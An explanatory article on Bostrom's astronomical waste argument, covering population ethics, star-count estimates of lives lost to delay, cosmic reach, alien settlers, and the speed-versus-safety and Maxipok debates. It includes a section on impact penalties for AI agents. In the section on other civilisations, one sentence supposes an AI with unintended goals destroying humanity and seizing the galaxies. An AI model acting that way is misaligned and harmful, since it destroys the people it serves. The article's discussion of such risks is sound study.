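# Astronomical waste and agents that give huge weight to distant, unobservable outcomes

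## What the argument and the problem are

Astronomical waste is the value that goes unrealised while the resources of the reachable universe go unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He points out that stars are giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with lives worth living. He argues that each second of delay in settling just our own supercluster of galaxies forgoes over ten trillion such lives, on his most cautious estimate. He concludes that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, should put the survival of civilisation before almost everything else, because extinction would forfeit all of those lives while delay would forfeit comparatively few.

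Bostrom wrote for moral philosophers, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent that adds up good or harm over a vast region. Places the agent will never see may outweigh everything around it in its total.

The meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted. Bostrom's subtitle is "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", and he first estimates what is lost by delay. Halfway through the paper he turns to the risk that settlement never happens, and readers took up that part. A 2007 blog post, *Astronomical Waste* (Peter, 2007), already summed up the paper as a case for devoting philanthropy mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, collects later examples. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the astronomical waste to expect if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal in 2019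 called extinction itself an astronomical waste. The entry's editors suggest calling this second meaning "astronomical stakes" and keeping "waste" for the losses from delay, but most writers have not followed them. Never settling space would be a far greater loss than settling it late, because a decade's delay loses only roughly a decade of a future that could run for billions of years.

### Expected utility

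Bostrom's argument relies on expected utility, the standard way of scoring options when their results are uncertain. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. To score an option, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery in which half the tickets pay $100, three in ten pay $300 and the remaining fifth pay $200. If every dollar is worth one unit of utility to the agent, the lottery scores 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, so the agent should choose a ticket over a certain $170 but take a certain $190 instead of a ticket. According to the entry, the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends is that a rational agent picks the option with the highest score,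 but this theory has several serious challengers, and one challenge comes from utilities that grow without limit.

When outcomes are not sums of money, the usual method derives their numerical values from a person's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she finds it exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a value of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. These values represent how strongly she prefers one destination to another, as revealed by her attitude to gambles.

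Nothing in the argument so far requires anyone to count distant lives. A woman who cared only about her own village could consistently maximise expected utility. The numbers become astronomical only if we also assume, as a claim about value rather than choice, that utility keeps rising in proportion to the number of good lives, wherever and whenever people live them.

### Whose welfare adds up

Bostrom calls a view aggregative if it does not count one person's welfare for less merely because many other people also have happy lives. His argument applies to views that value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure, so long as they are aggregative and do not discount value for coming later. He adds that both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. For example, diversity may be part of what is good, and each added person may contribute less of it as the population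 grows. The conclusion may still hold if another part of what is good is aggregative.

The simplest aggregative view is the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article on how utilitarians compare populations of different sizes, expresses this total as N × Q, the number of people times their average quality of life. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred people at level 5 both have a total of 1,000, so the total view ranks the two worlds equally. Adding a happy person increases the total by that person's well-being, regardless of how many happy people already exist.

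Other views break that link. On the average view, only Q matters, so trillions of new lives at the present average would add no value. On variable value theories, each extra life counts for less as the population grows, so for any given quality of life the total approaches a ceiling. Critical level theories are still aggregative, like the total view. They hold that a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some threshold, but that threshold doesn't change with the number of people. If future lives exceed it, their total value is still astronomical.

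The multiplication that produces Bostrom's large figure also leads to the best-known problem with the total view. A large enough N can make up for any fall in Q that still leaves lives barely worth living, so the total view ranks a huge population with such lives above a smaller flourishing one. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some defenders of the total view answer that human intuition is bad at handling very large numbers and adding up many small values. If they are right, the intuition that trillions of unborn people cannot matter so much is open to the same doubt. That would remove one reason to reject Bostrom's sum, but it would not be a reason to accept it.

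Person-affecting views reject the sum at an earlier point. *Population Ethics* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for the idea, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The standard version rests on two principles. One outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and existing and never existing are not comparable in terms of a person's own welfare. Together they imply that the lives settlement would create give no reason to pursue it, because no one is worse off for never having been born. Extinction would still be bad for the people whose lives it cut short. But if existence cannot be better for the person who comes to exist, it cannot be worse either, so the principles also imply that bringing someone into a life of unrelieved suffering would not make the outcome worse, which few people accept.

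Aggregation is compatible with both the total view and the person-affecting view, even though the two views conflict. One can add up welfare without discounting large numbers and still count only people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom treats this combination separately, and it leads him to a different balance between speed and safety.

### When the remote part of a sum decides

Suppose an agent's utility is the sum of a near part, covering its surroundings, and a far part, covering everything else. When it compares options A and B, what counts is the difference between their scores:

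EU(A) − EU(B) = [near(A) − near(B)] + [far(A) − far(B)]

where each term is an expected value. Sheer size does not make the second bracket large. A distant region might contain a trillion times as much value as the agent's home town, but if the choice between A and B makes no difference to what the agent expects there, the region contributes the same amount to both scores and drops out. The remote part decides only when the options differ in their expected effect on it, by more than they differ nearby and in the opposite direction.

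That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Let one good life be worth one unit. Option A saves a hundred people for certain, so it is worth 100 units. Option B saves no one nearby, but it adds one in a billion to the probability that a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) good lives will one day exist. Its expected value is 10¹⁵ divided by 10⁹, or a million units, which is ten thousand times as much as A's. These numbers are invented, but 10¹⁵ lives is modest compared with Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster could hold about 10²³ biological humans at any one time.

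Someone who finds it absurd to rank B higher can deny that anybody has a one-in-a-billion influence over such a thing, or that value keeps rising in proportion to the number of lives. They can also accept both claims but refuse to multiply the probability by the value. This means rejecting what philosophers call fanaticism, the principle that, for any certain good, even the tiniest chance of a large enough good is worth more.

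### Far in time, far in space, and beyond observation

"Remote" in this debate covers three different things, and arguments about one of them often pass for arguments about another.

An outcome can be remote in time. Engineers who bury nuclear waste may affect people who live in the same valley ten thousand years from now. The place is nearby and no law of physics prevents the effect, but the engineers cannot forecast it reliably. Remoteness in time is the kind that matters most for longtermism, which Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, defines as the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. Tarsney considers the natural objection that these effects may be so hard to predict that near-term considerations should decide our choices, however important the far future is.

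Distance also limits what an agent can affect. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that distance at 16.5 billion light years today and calls everything within it the affectable universe. The observable universe is much larger, with a present radius of 46.4 billion light years, and less than 5 per cent of the galaxies astronomers can now observe are close enough for anything done on Earth to ever affect them. We see the rest only by light that left them long ago. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a small patch of sky, are already too far away for us ever to see them as they are today. An agent that counts only what its own acts cause can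 leave the galaxies it cannot affect out of its comparisons, since they contribute equally to every option. Ord stresses that these figures depend on the standard cosmological model, and they would change if the expansion did not keep accelerating.

Finally, the agent may never be able to observe the outcome. This depends on the agent as well as on the outcome. The engineers will not live to see the valley in ten thousand years, but its inhabitants then will. Physics would limit what even an immortal agent could observe if it never left home. Ord points out that a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light could report back to Earth only from the inner half of the affectable radius. That inner half encloses an eighth of the volume, so people who stayed on Earth could never learn what their intervention had achieved in about seven-eighths of the region they could in principle affect.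 Descendants who travelled there could find out. They could also see regions that no one will ever see from Earth, out to about 79.4 billion light years from here.

People understandably confuse distance in space, distance in time and unobservability, because they often occur together. Nothing travels faster than light, so anything we cause far away in space must also happen far in the future, when we will not be around to observe it. The lives in Bostrom's estimate are remote from his readers in all three ways. They are still observable in principle, since the people living them would observe them, and a civilisation that lasted could keep in touch with its neighbours for a very long time. Doubts about one kind of remoteness therefore may not apply to another. Scepticism about forecasting is little reason not to care about what happens now in a distant place, and a limit on how far our influence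 can travel does not reduce the weight of the next million years on Earth.

### The same structure in a machine's penalty

For a human being, a utility function is a summary of preferences that she already has. For an artificial agent, a designer can write one down: a rule that gives each predicted outcome a score, with a program that searches for the action whose expected score is highest. (The reward that engineers use to train a system is a different matter. It shapes what the system learns to do, and need not become a goal that the system then pursues.)

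A written score tends to leave things out. In a standard example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, a vase stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in the reward concerns vases. One response is to add an impact measure, a number for how much the agent changes the world, and to subtract it:

score = reward − λ × impact

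where λ sets how heavily impact counts. The designer hopes to discourage damage in general without having to list every kind of damage.

Measuring an action's effect on the world becomes difficult when "the world" means the whole universe. In *Safe impact measure* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky considered counting the particles that an action influences. By his figures, a one-gram mass on Earth pulls the Moon toward it with an acceleration of about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and every sneeze has a slight gravitational effect on atoms in distant galaxies, so every action influences practically everything it can reach. Measuring how far the particles are expected to shift instead does not help much, because small disturbances grow in chaotic systems and even a sneeze would eventually produce a very large total shift. He worried that either measure might give every plan a high score and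 so fail to distinguish the dangerous ones.

Three years later, in *Worrying about the Vase*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, made a related complaint about a penalty on the total displacement of particles. Random effects throughout the universe would dominate the penalty, and nothing ties the measure to events on Earth. Turner proposed a list of permitted kinds of change, which he hoped would reduce several faults, including "assigning astronomically-large weight to side effects happening throughout the universe". He added that an agent that came up with plans for blowing up distant stars would indeed commit "astronomical waste". The phrase is partly a pun on Bostrom's term, but the two problems are related because both involve adding up a quantity over a region far larger than the agent's surroundings, where the distant part of the total can swamp the nearby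 part.

Bostrom and Turner draw different conclusions from this. Bostrom is adding up a good, and he thinks a utilitarian who sees how large the remote part is should change her priorities to match. Turner is dealing with a penalty for harm, which a designer introduced to protect things like vases, and he regards it as a defect that the penalty also counts distant supernovae. His list of permitted changes could include whatever happens among the stars, which he called an improvement on earlier measures but not a solution to the problem of weight.

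## Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost to delay

Bostrom wants a lower bound on the number of lives lost to each period of delay. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already used the rate at which entropy increases to estimate that our supercluster loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives for every century that settlement is delayed. Bostrom sets this figure aside because it assumes that people could have used all the lost entropy. No known technology comes close to doing that, so the assumption is too generous for a lower bound. He prefers to count stars, estimate how much computing each one could power, and divide by the computing that one human life requires.

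### The calculation

He starts from rough inputs. Our own supercluster, known as the Virgo Supercluster, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating enough of a person's surroundings to make the experience convincing would add little to that. So:

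10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star = 10⁵⁵ operations per second

10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds running at once

If each mind lives for about a century, that makes 10³⁸ lives per century, which is Bostrom's figure. He does not state the length of a life, but his numbers are consistent only if it is roughly a hundred years. A century is about 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss comes to 3.2 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which he rounds up to 10²⁹. Later in the paper he writes that settling the supercluster one second earlier would create "more than" 10²⁹ lives. That is about three times what the division supports, but the difference does not affect his argument.

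Bostrom also makes the estimate for biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. He supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at a time, and dividing by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3.2 × 10¹³ lives per second. Bostrom states this figure, his most cautious estimate, as "over ten trillion". It is 10¹⁵ times smaller than the figure for simulated people.

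### How wrong the inputs could be

The computing power of a star is the most speculative input. Bostrom took the figure from an unpublished 2002 manuscript by Robert Bradbury, and it assumes machinery built with molecular precision. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so at 10⁴² operations per second, each operation could use about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly a hundred thousand times less. The figure therefore breaks no known physical law, but this is poor evidence that anyone could build the computer.

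Collecting the energy looks less far-fetched. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe a swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the surface and launch the material into orbit as more collectors, which would beam back power for further mining. They calculate that this feedback loop would consume the whole planet in 31 years. They assume full automation, and they concede that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build it.

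Even large errors in these inputs would leave the numbers enormous. If simulating a brain took a million times more computing than Bostrom allows, the supercluster could still run 10³² minds at once, a billion times the biological population it could support. The table below applies his assumptions per star to smaller and larger regions, with each life lasting a century. The star count for the Milky Way comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, and the count for the affectable universe comes from Ord.

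| Region in use | Stars | Biological lives per second | Simulated lives per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | 3 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Virgo Supercluster | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Affectable universe | 10²¹ to 10²³ | 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10³⁶ to 3 × 10³⁸ |

Bostrom's argument requires either interstellar settlement or simulated minds, but not both. A civilisation that never left the solar system could lose 3 × 10¹⁵ simulated lives per second of delay. Without simulations, leaving the supercluster empty could lose trillions of biological lives per second. If both are impossible, the argument from delay fails, because one star would support about ten billion people and Earth already has over eight billion.

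Extinction would still be a very large loss in that case. Bostrom argued in 2013 that, even on his most conservative assumptions, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. That implies a future of about 10¹⁶ lives, which a steady population of one billion would reach in a billion years. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) gives a billion years as roughly how long Earth could remain habitable for humans. It also estimates that we have a little over 200,000 years left if we last only as long as a typical mammalian species. With a population of ten billion, about 2 × 10¹³ people would live in that period. Bostrom's cautious estimate of the lives lost to a single second of delay in settling the supercluster is higher than that.

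Whether simulated minds have experiences is a yes-or-no question, unlike an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten or a thousand. If they have none, the simulated column of the table counts for nothing, and a utilitarian must use the biological one. For someone who is unsure, the simulated figure still dominates an expected-value calculation. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance that simulated minds have experiences, 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second count as 3 × 10¹⁹, about a million times the biological figure. A reader who distrusts such multiplication can use the biological estimate alone, which is already large enough for Bostrom's purpose.

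The value of the lives matters more than their number, because a negative value would reverse the case against delay, which no plausible error in the star count could do. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worthwhile, and calls this a weak assumption. People commonly suppose that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. But those in charge might not provide them. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* attributes most of the expected badness of the future to scenarios where indifferent or malicious agents are in control. If the average life had even slightly negative value, each second of delay would prevent a great deal of suffering, and a larger population would strengthen the case for waiting.

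### How much is within reach

Bostrom restricted himself to the Virgo Supercluster because it was big enough to make his point. The affectable universe is far larger, with about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars by Ord's estimate. If each star supported ten billion people, as Bostrom assumed, it could hold 10³¹ to 10³³ people at a time. With the computers he envisaged, it could run 10⁴⁶ to 10⁴⁸ minds.

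These figures are upper limits, since a ship would have to travel at almost the speed of light to reach the edge. A ship travelling at a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance. That is still at least 10¹⁸ stars, a hundred thousand times as many as in Bostrom's supercluster. Ord notes that a civilisation travelling at less than about 0.2 per cent of light speed might never leave the Milky Way.

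Armstrong and Sandberg tried to work out how hard such a journey would be because they were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when they could have arisen in so many places. In their scheme, each galaxy receives a small machine instead of a fleet of colonists. The machine can copy itself and build whatever else it needs on arrival. They assume that it weighs 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn of about a gram can already turn soil and sunlight into an oak. Most of the launch mass is the rocket that slows the machine down as it arrives.

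One version uses nuclear fusion for braking. The 15-tonne probes leave at 80 per cent of the speed of light, two for each of 762 million galaxies. Launching them all would take about six hours of the power from the swarm around the Sun, which explains the paper's title. The launch time depends heavily on the size of the replicator. At 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as a reasonable upper limit, the same launch would take 11,400 years, which hardly matters in a project lasting billions of years.

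Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent. Ord's figure of 20 billion is higher partly because he considers light itself, and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and let their probes coast, so that the expansion of space gradually slows them. The two estimates are therefore closer than they look. On both, Bostrom's supercluster is a tiny part of what a capable civilisation could reach, although neither shows that a machine could still work after millions of years between galaxies.

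### The fraction lost each year

The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year permanently out of our reach. Ord points out that this is thousands of stars every second, yet only one part in five billion per year of the volume of space we could affect. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2 per cent, a billion years about 20 per cent, and ten billion years about 80 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years we could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

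In a 2013 post, also called *Astronomical waste*, Paul Christiano had proposed a bound on the yearly loss. He argued that if the universe is at least ten billion years old, the value still accessible should not be falling by more than about one part in ten billion a year. (An online abstract of the post also gives the bound as 0.0000001, a thousand times larger, but only one in ten billion fits the argument.) Presumably, a much faster decline would have left almost nothing by now. A steady loss of one part in ten billion a year would leave about a quarter of the original value after 13.8 billion years, whereas a loss ten times as fast would leave about a millionth, and it would be strange to find ourselves so near the end. But the rate may not have been steady, and Ord's figure, which is based on the measured expansion of the universe, is twice the bound, so Christiano's argument is better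 taken as a guide to the order of magnitude.

Delay puts galaxies out of reach, and it also wastes the energy that reachable stars radiate in the meantime. How much this second loss matters depends on where a civilisation would get its energy. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass. A civilisation that could get its energy from black holes would therefore have lost very little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived.

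A civilisation might even do better to wait before using its energy. The minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. By Ord's figures, the same energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years as it does today. He treats this as an upper limit, because hardware may not work reliably at such low temperatures, and he notes that some physicists have questioned whether the strategy is useful. If something like it is feasible, though, Bostrom's 10²⁹ lives per second overstates what the supercluster loses through delay. His figure measures how many lives the idle stars could be supporting now, and a civilisation that waited could create most of those lives later with energy it had not yet used. Delay would still cause some permanent loss, because the region the civilisation could reach is shrinking.

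### If someone else uses the resources

The estimates so far treat resources as wasted unless people from Earth use them. Peter observed in 2007 that Bostrom's conclusion would fail if other intelligent life very probably occupied most of the universe already, but he knew of no plausible argument that the probability was that high. Bostrom had already noted in a footnote that the larger the region considered, the less certain we can be that another civilisation will not have colonised significant parts of it before we could get there.

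If travel between galaxies is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg describe, it would be easy for aliens too. They calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. We see no sign that any did, which is some evidence that expanding civilisations are rare in our neighbourhood. It is weaker evidence about the outer parts of the affectable universe, where others could arrive long before us.

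The 2025 post *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* offers a best guess that, if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would eventually take 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used. Its more conservative calculation gives 64 per cent.

Both figures depend on some form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, including what similar agents elsewhere will do. The mildest version in the post keeps ordinary cause and effect but adds that we control the choices of our exact copies. Those copies would be more numerous where civilisations like ours are common, so someone choosing on behalf of all her copies should give extra weight to crowded regions, where neighbours would soon fill any gap. The 84 per cent figure does not apply to someone who counts only the effects she herself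 causes, because she has no such reason to give those regions extra weight.

Taken at face value, the best guess implies that 16 per cent of the resources would go unused after human extinction, and the conservative figure implies 36 per cent. This reduces the loss by a factor of about six or three, which is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty in the number of stars within reach. The biological total would still be at least 10³⁰ people at a time.

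The adjustment also depends on what other civilisations would do with the resources. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* says that if they would take everything anyway, what humanity adds depends entirely on how much good it would create compared with them. Another post in the series combines the 84 per cent with 90 per cent confidence that other civilisations would create value about as efficiently as ours. This gives a discount of roughly 75 per cent, which makes humanity's survival worth about a quarter of what Bostrom's method suggests. The 90 per cent is hard to check, since nobody has observed another civilisation. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that non-human settlers would make worse use of space than our descendants, in which case the discount should be smaller. If they would fill space with suffering,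 the adjustment could even raise the value of humanity's survival above Bostrom's figure.

All of this applies differently to delay. A civilisation that sets out late may find that others have already settled galaxies it could have had, but those galaxies are still being used. Human failure also does not always leave space open to others. An AI with goals its makers never intended might destroy humanity, then settle the same galaxies and keep other civilisations out. For this reason, *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring* argues for giving that outcome more weight relative to extinctions that leave the region empty.

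## Whether the lost value favours speed or safety

Bostrom considers, but rejects, the argument that hurrying settlement is the best thing anyone could do because each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. Making the economy slightly more productive might bring settlement forward by a second, and he thinks few other good causes could achieve as much. But this compares speed only with ordinary good works, and a utilitarian also has to count the possibility that settlement never happens.

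### Why a little safety outweighs a long delay

Suppose the resources last T years, a civilisation that used them throughout would produce a total value V, and the probability that it survives to do so is p. A delay of d years loses the fraction d/T of the total, so the expected value is:

EV = p × V × (1 − d/T)

If T is a billion years, a year's delay loses one part in a billion of the future's value. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × V. If survival were otherwise almost certain, a delay of 0.01 × 10⁹ years, or ten million years, would cancel that gain. If the chance of survival were only 50 per cent, raising it to 51 per cent would be worth a delay of nearly 20 million years, because a delay loses less expected value when the future may never come. This is why Bostrom writes that a percentage point is worth "over" ten million years. The delays we could realistically cause or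 prevent last years or decades.

V multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out. The number of stars therefore doesn't affect the choice between speed and safety, though it matters a great deal when we compare either with, say, curing malaria. On Bostrom's cautious figures, the supercluster could support about 10³⁰ biological lives over a billion years. A decade's delay would lose 10²² of them, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 10²⁸ in expectation, a million times as many. If we use Ord's estimate that one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year, a percentage point is worth about 50 million years of delay.

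Speed may still matter because it affects the chance of survival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can already create technologies that could destroy it but is still too poor to pay for much protection. Faster growth could end that period sooner. If waiting carried an extinction risk of one in a million per year, the expected loss from that risk would be a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. A utilitarian who accepted Aschenbrenner's argument would therefore favour faster growth as a way to reduce extinction risk.

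In 2003 Bostrom reduced the utilitarian's task to "Minimize existential risk!" He later restated this as Maxipok, a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. Under Maxipok, they should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Survival alone does not make an outcome OK, because a global tyranny that nobody could ever escape would count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived under it.

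Haste can be a mistake even for someone who takes survival for granted and wants only to reach as many galaxies as possible. Stuart Armstrong argued in *To reduce astronomical waste* (2013) that we should take our time over research and then travel very fast. If we ignore the expansion of space, a probe sent to a galaxy a billion light years away would arrive about ten million years sooner at 99 per cent of the speed of light than at 98 per cent. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, going from half the speed of light to 99 per cent multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by about 35, whereas waiting a million years loses only about one galaxy in five thousand. One reader objected that settling the nearest galaxies early would provide far more resources for the research, which is a good reason to start nearby but does not undermine Armstrong's point about long journeys.

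### Beckstead's adjustment

Even if safety matters more than speed, something else we could do for the distant future might matter more still. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, distinguishes the direct benefits of an act, such as curing a child's blindness, from its effects on the pace of development and on what he calls the world's trajectory, the broad way the future unfolds. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mainly sped up development. The framers of the US Constitution changed the trajectory, because they could easily have written a different document and the one they wrote is now hard to change.

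Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, and lasting improvements in values or institutions are smaller ones. Beckstead finds it plausible that reducing existential risk matters more than direct benefits or faster development, but he sees no comparable argument that it matters more than these smaller trajectory changes. Extinction is a much bigger problem than slightly worse social norms, but which problem is better to work on also depends on how many people are already working on each and how much difference another person could make.

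Beckstead therefore revises Bostrom's conclusion. In his reconstruction, Bostrom concludes that what we should do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk. Beckstead concludes instead that it depends mainly on how they affect the world's trajectory. His version is more likely to be true, since every reduction in existential risk is also a trajectory change, but it gives less guidance. He thinks it favours broad measures, such as better education and political systems, because nobody can predict which small changes will last. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* restates the case from the premise that the importance of shaping the long-term future grows roughly in proportion to the number of people we expect to live in it.

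These considerations do not restore the argument for speed. If the future lasts a billion years, a trajectory change that made all of it just 0.1 per cent better would be worth a million years of delay.

Bostrom replied by email that a principle can always be made safer by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best", which is indisputable but useless as guidance. He pointed out that Maxipok already covers many trajectory changes, because becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state is an existential catastrophe. Maxipok also leaves open whether direct or indirect methods reduce risk best. But he conceded that the concept is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good. He suggested that they may not, because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. Beckstead answered that we would need to be highly confident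 of this before ranking risk reduction above other trajectory changes on the basis of the astronomical waste argument alone.

### The case against Maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which the research group Forethought published in January, makes the disagreement precise. It compares an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and b. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future under x and b, provided no such catastrophe occurs. If we count a future after a catastrophe as worth zero, x improves on b by PxKx − PbKb, which we can rewrite as:

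(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the value of making catastrophe less likely, which the paper calls existential impact. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is the value of making the future better if we avoid catastrophe, which it calls trajectory impact.

To show how the two can conflict, the paper imagines that small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If the future without this government is worth 1 whenever humanity survives, the result is:

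(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok recommends the government because of the +0.01, but the −0.05 makes it the worse choice. With these effects, it would be worth creating only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5 per cent.

One invented case cannot refute a rule of thumb, so *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a looser version of Maxipok, which says that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. With some modest further assumptions, this would follow if likely futures fell into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and nothing we did could produce a future outside them. The paper calls this claim Dichotomy. If it were true, Kx − Kb would always be close to zero, and we could improve our prospects only by making the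 bad cluster less likely.

Bostrom suggests that any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, which would support Dichotomy. One reason to expect this is that people soon run out of selfish uses for wealth. In a vastly richer future, someone with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything on it. But some selfish desires have no limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to own as many galaxies as possible. Other people might spend their fortunes on mistaken moral goals, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. A low enough cap on value would also put most surviving civilisations close to the best, but a cap has its own problems.

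The defence that is hardest to dismiss is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other likely use that a future without it would be almost worthless by comparison. This defence requires neither convergence nor a cap. The paper calls the best use "valorium", which for a hedonist might be whatever machinery produces the most pleasure per joule. It considers whether the best uses are more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other likely uses with positive value. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is some evidence that experiences vary enormously. But our perception of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. Most people would also prefer ten years as good as their best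 experiences to a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience. Human preferences are weak evidence about beings who could feel things we cannot, and the paper leaves the question open.

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, Dichotomy may still be false, because different groups could divide the resources. If groups devoted to valorium controlled a third of the galaxies, the future would have about a third of its possible value, and other shares could give it almost any value between zero and the maximum. Slightly increasing that share before settlement begins would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. This reply is stronger than the paper's doubts about how good the best experiences could be, because it works even if valorium is that good. It does require that the division lasts and that people today can influence it.

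Uncertainty about Dichotomy also counts against it. If we are unsure whether futures fall into two clusters, as Dichotomy claims, or are spread out, the average of the two distributions has substantial probability in the middle. A defender could give Dichotomy extra weight because the best futures would be far better if it were true. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to any theory on which they are better still, without limit, until the least credible theories determined the answer.

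*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that altruists work on any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Its proposals include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Both would slow down irreversible decisions, so someone can reject Maxipok and still share Bostrom's preference for caution over haste.

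### Speed for people already alive

The preference for safety over speed depends on counting the lives that space settlement would create. In the last part of his 2003 paper, Bostrom considers a utilitarian who counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Few future people would qualify, because any policy that significantly affects the future also changes who is born, so it rarely makes a particular future person better or worse off.

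If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, this utilitarian would consider extinction bad mainly because it would cut short six billion lives by an average of about 40 years. Bostrom puts that loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it would not automatically come before everything else.

He then argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to benefit below 1 per cent. Medicine might one day stop ageing, and forecasts about technology have a poor record. The value of that chance depends on how much people could gain from vast resources. Bill Gates does not seem much better off than many people with far less money, but future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers. If so, even a small chance could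 be worth an astronomical amount to people now alive. But they would have to survive until then, so the person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe.

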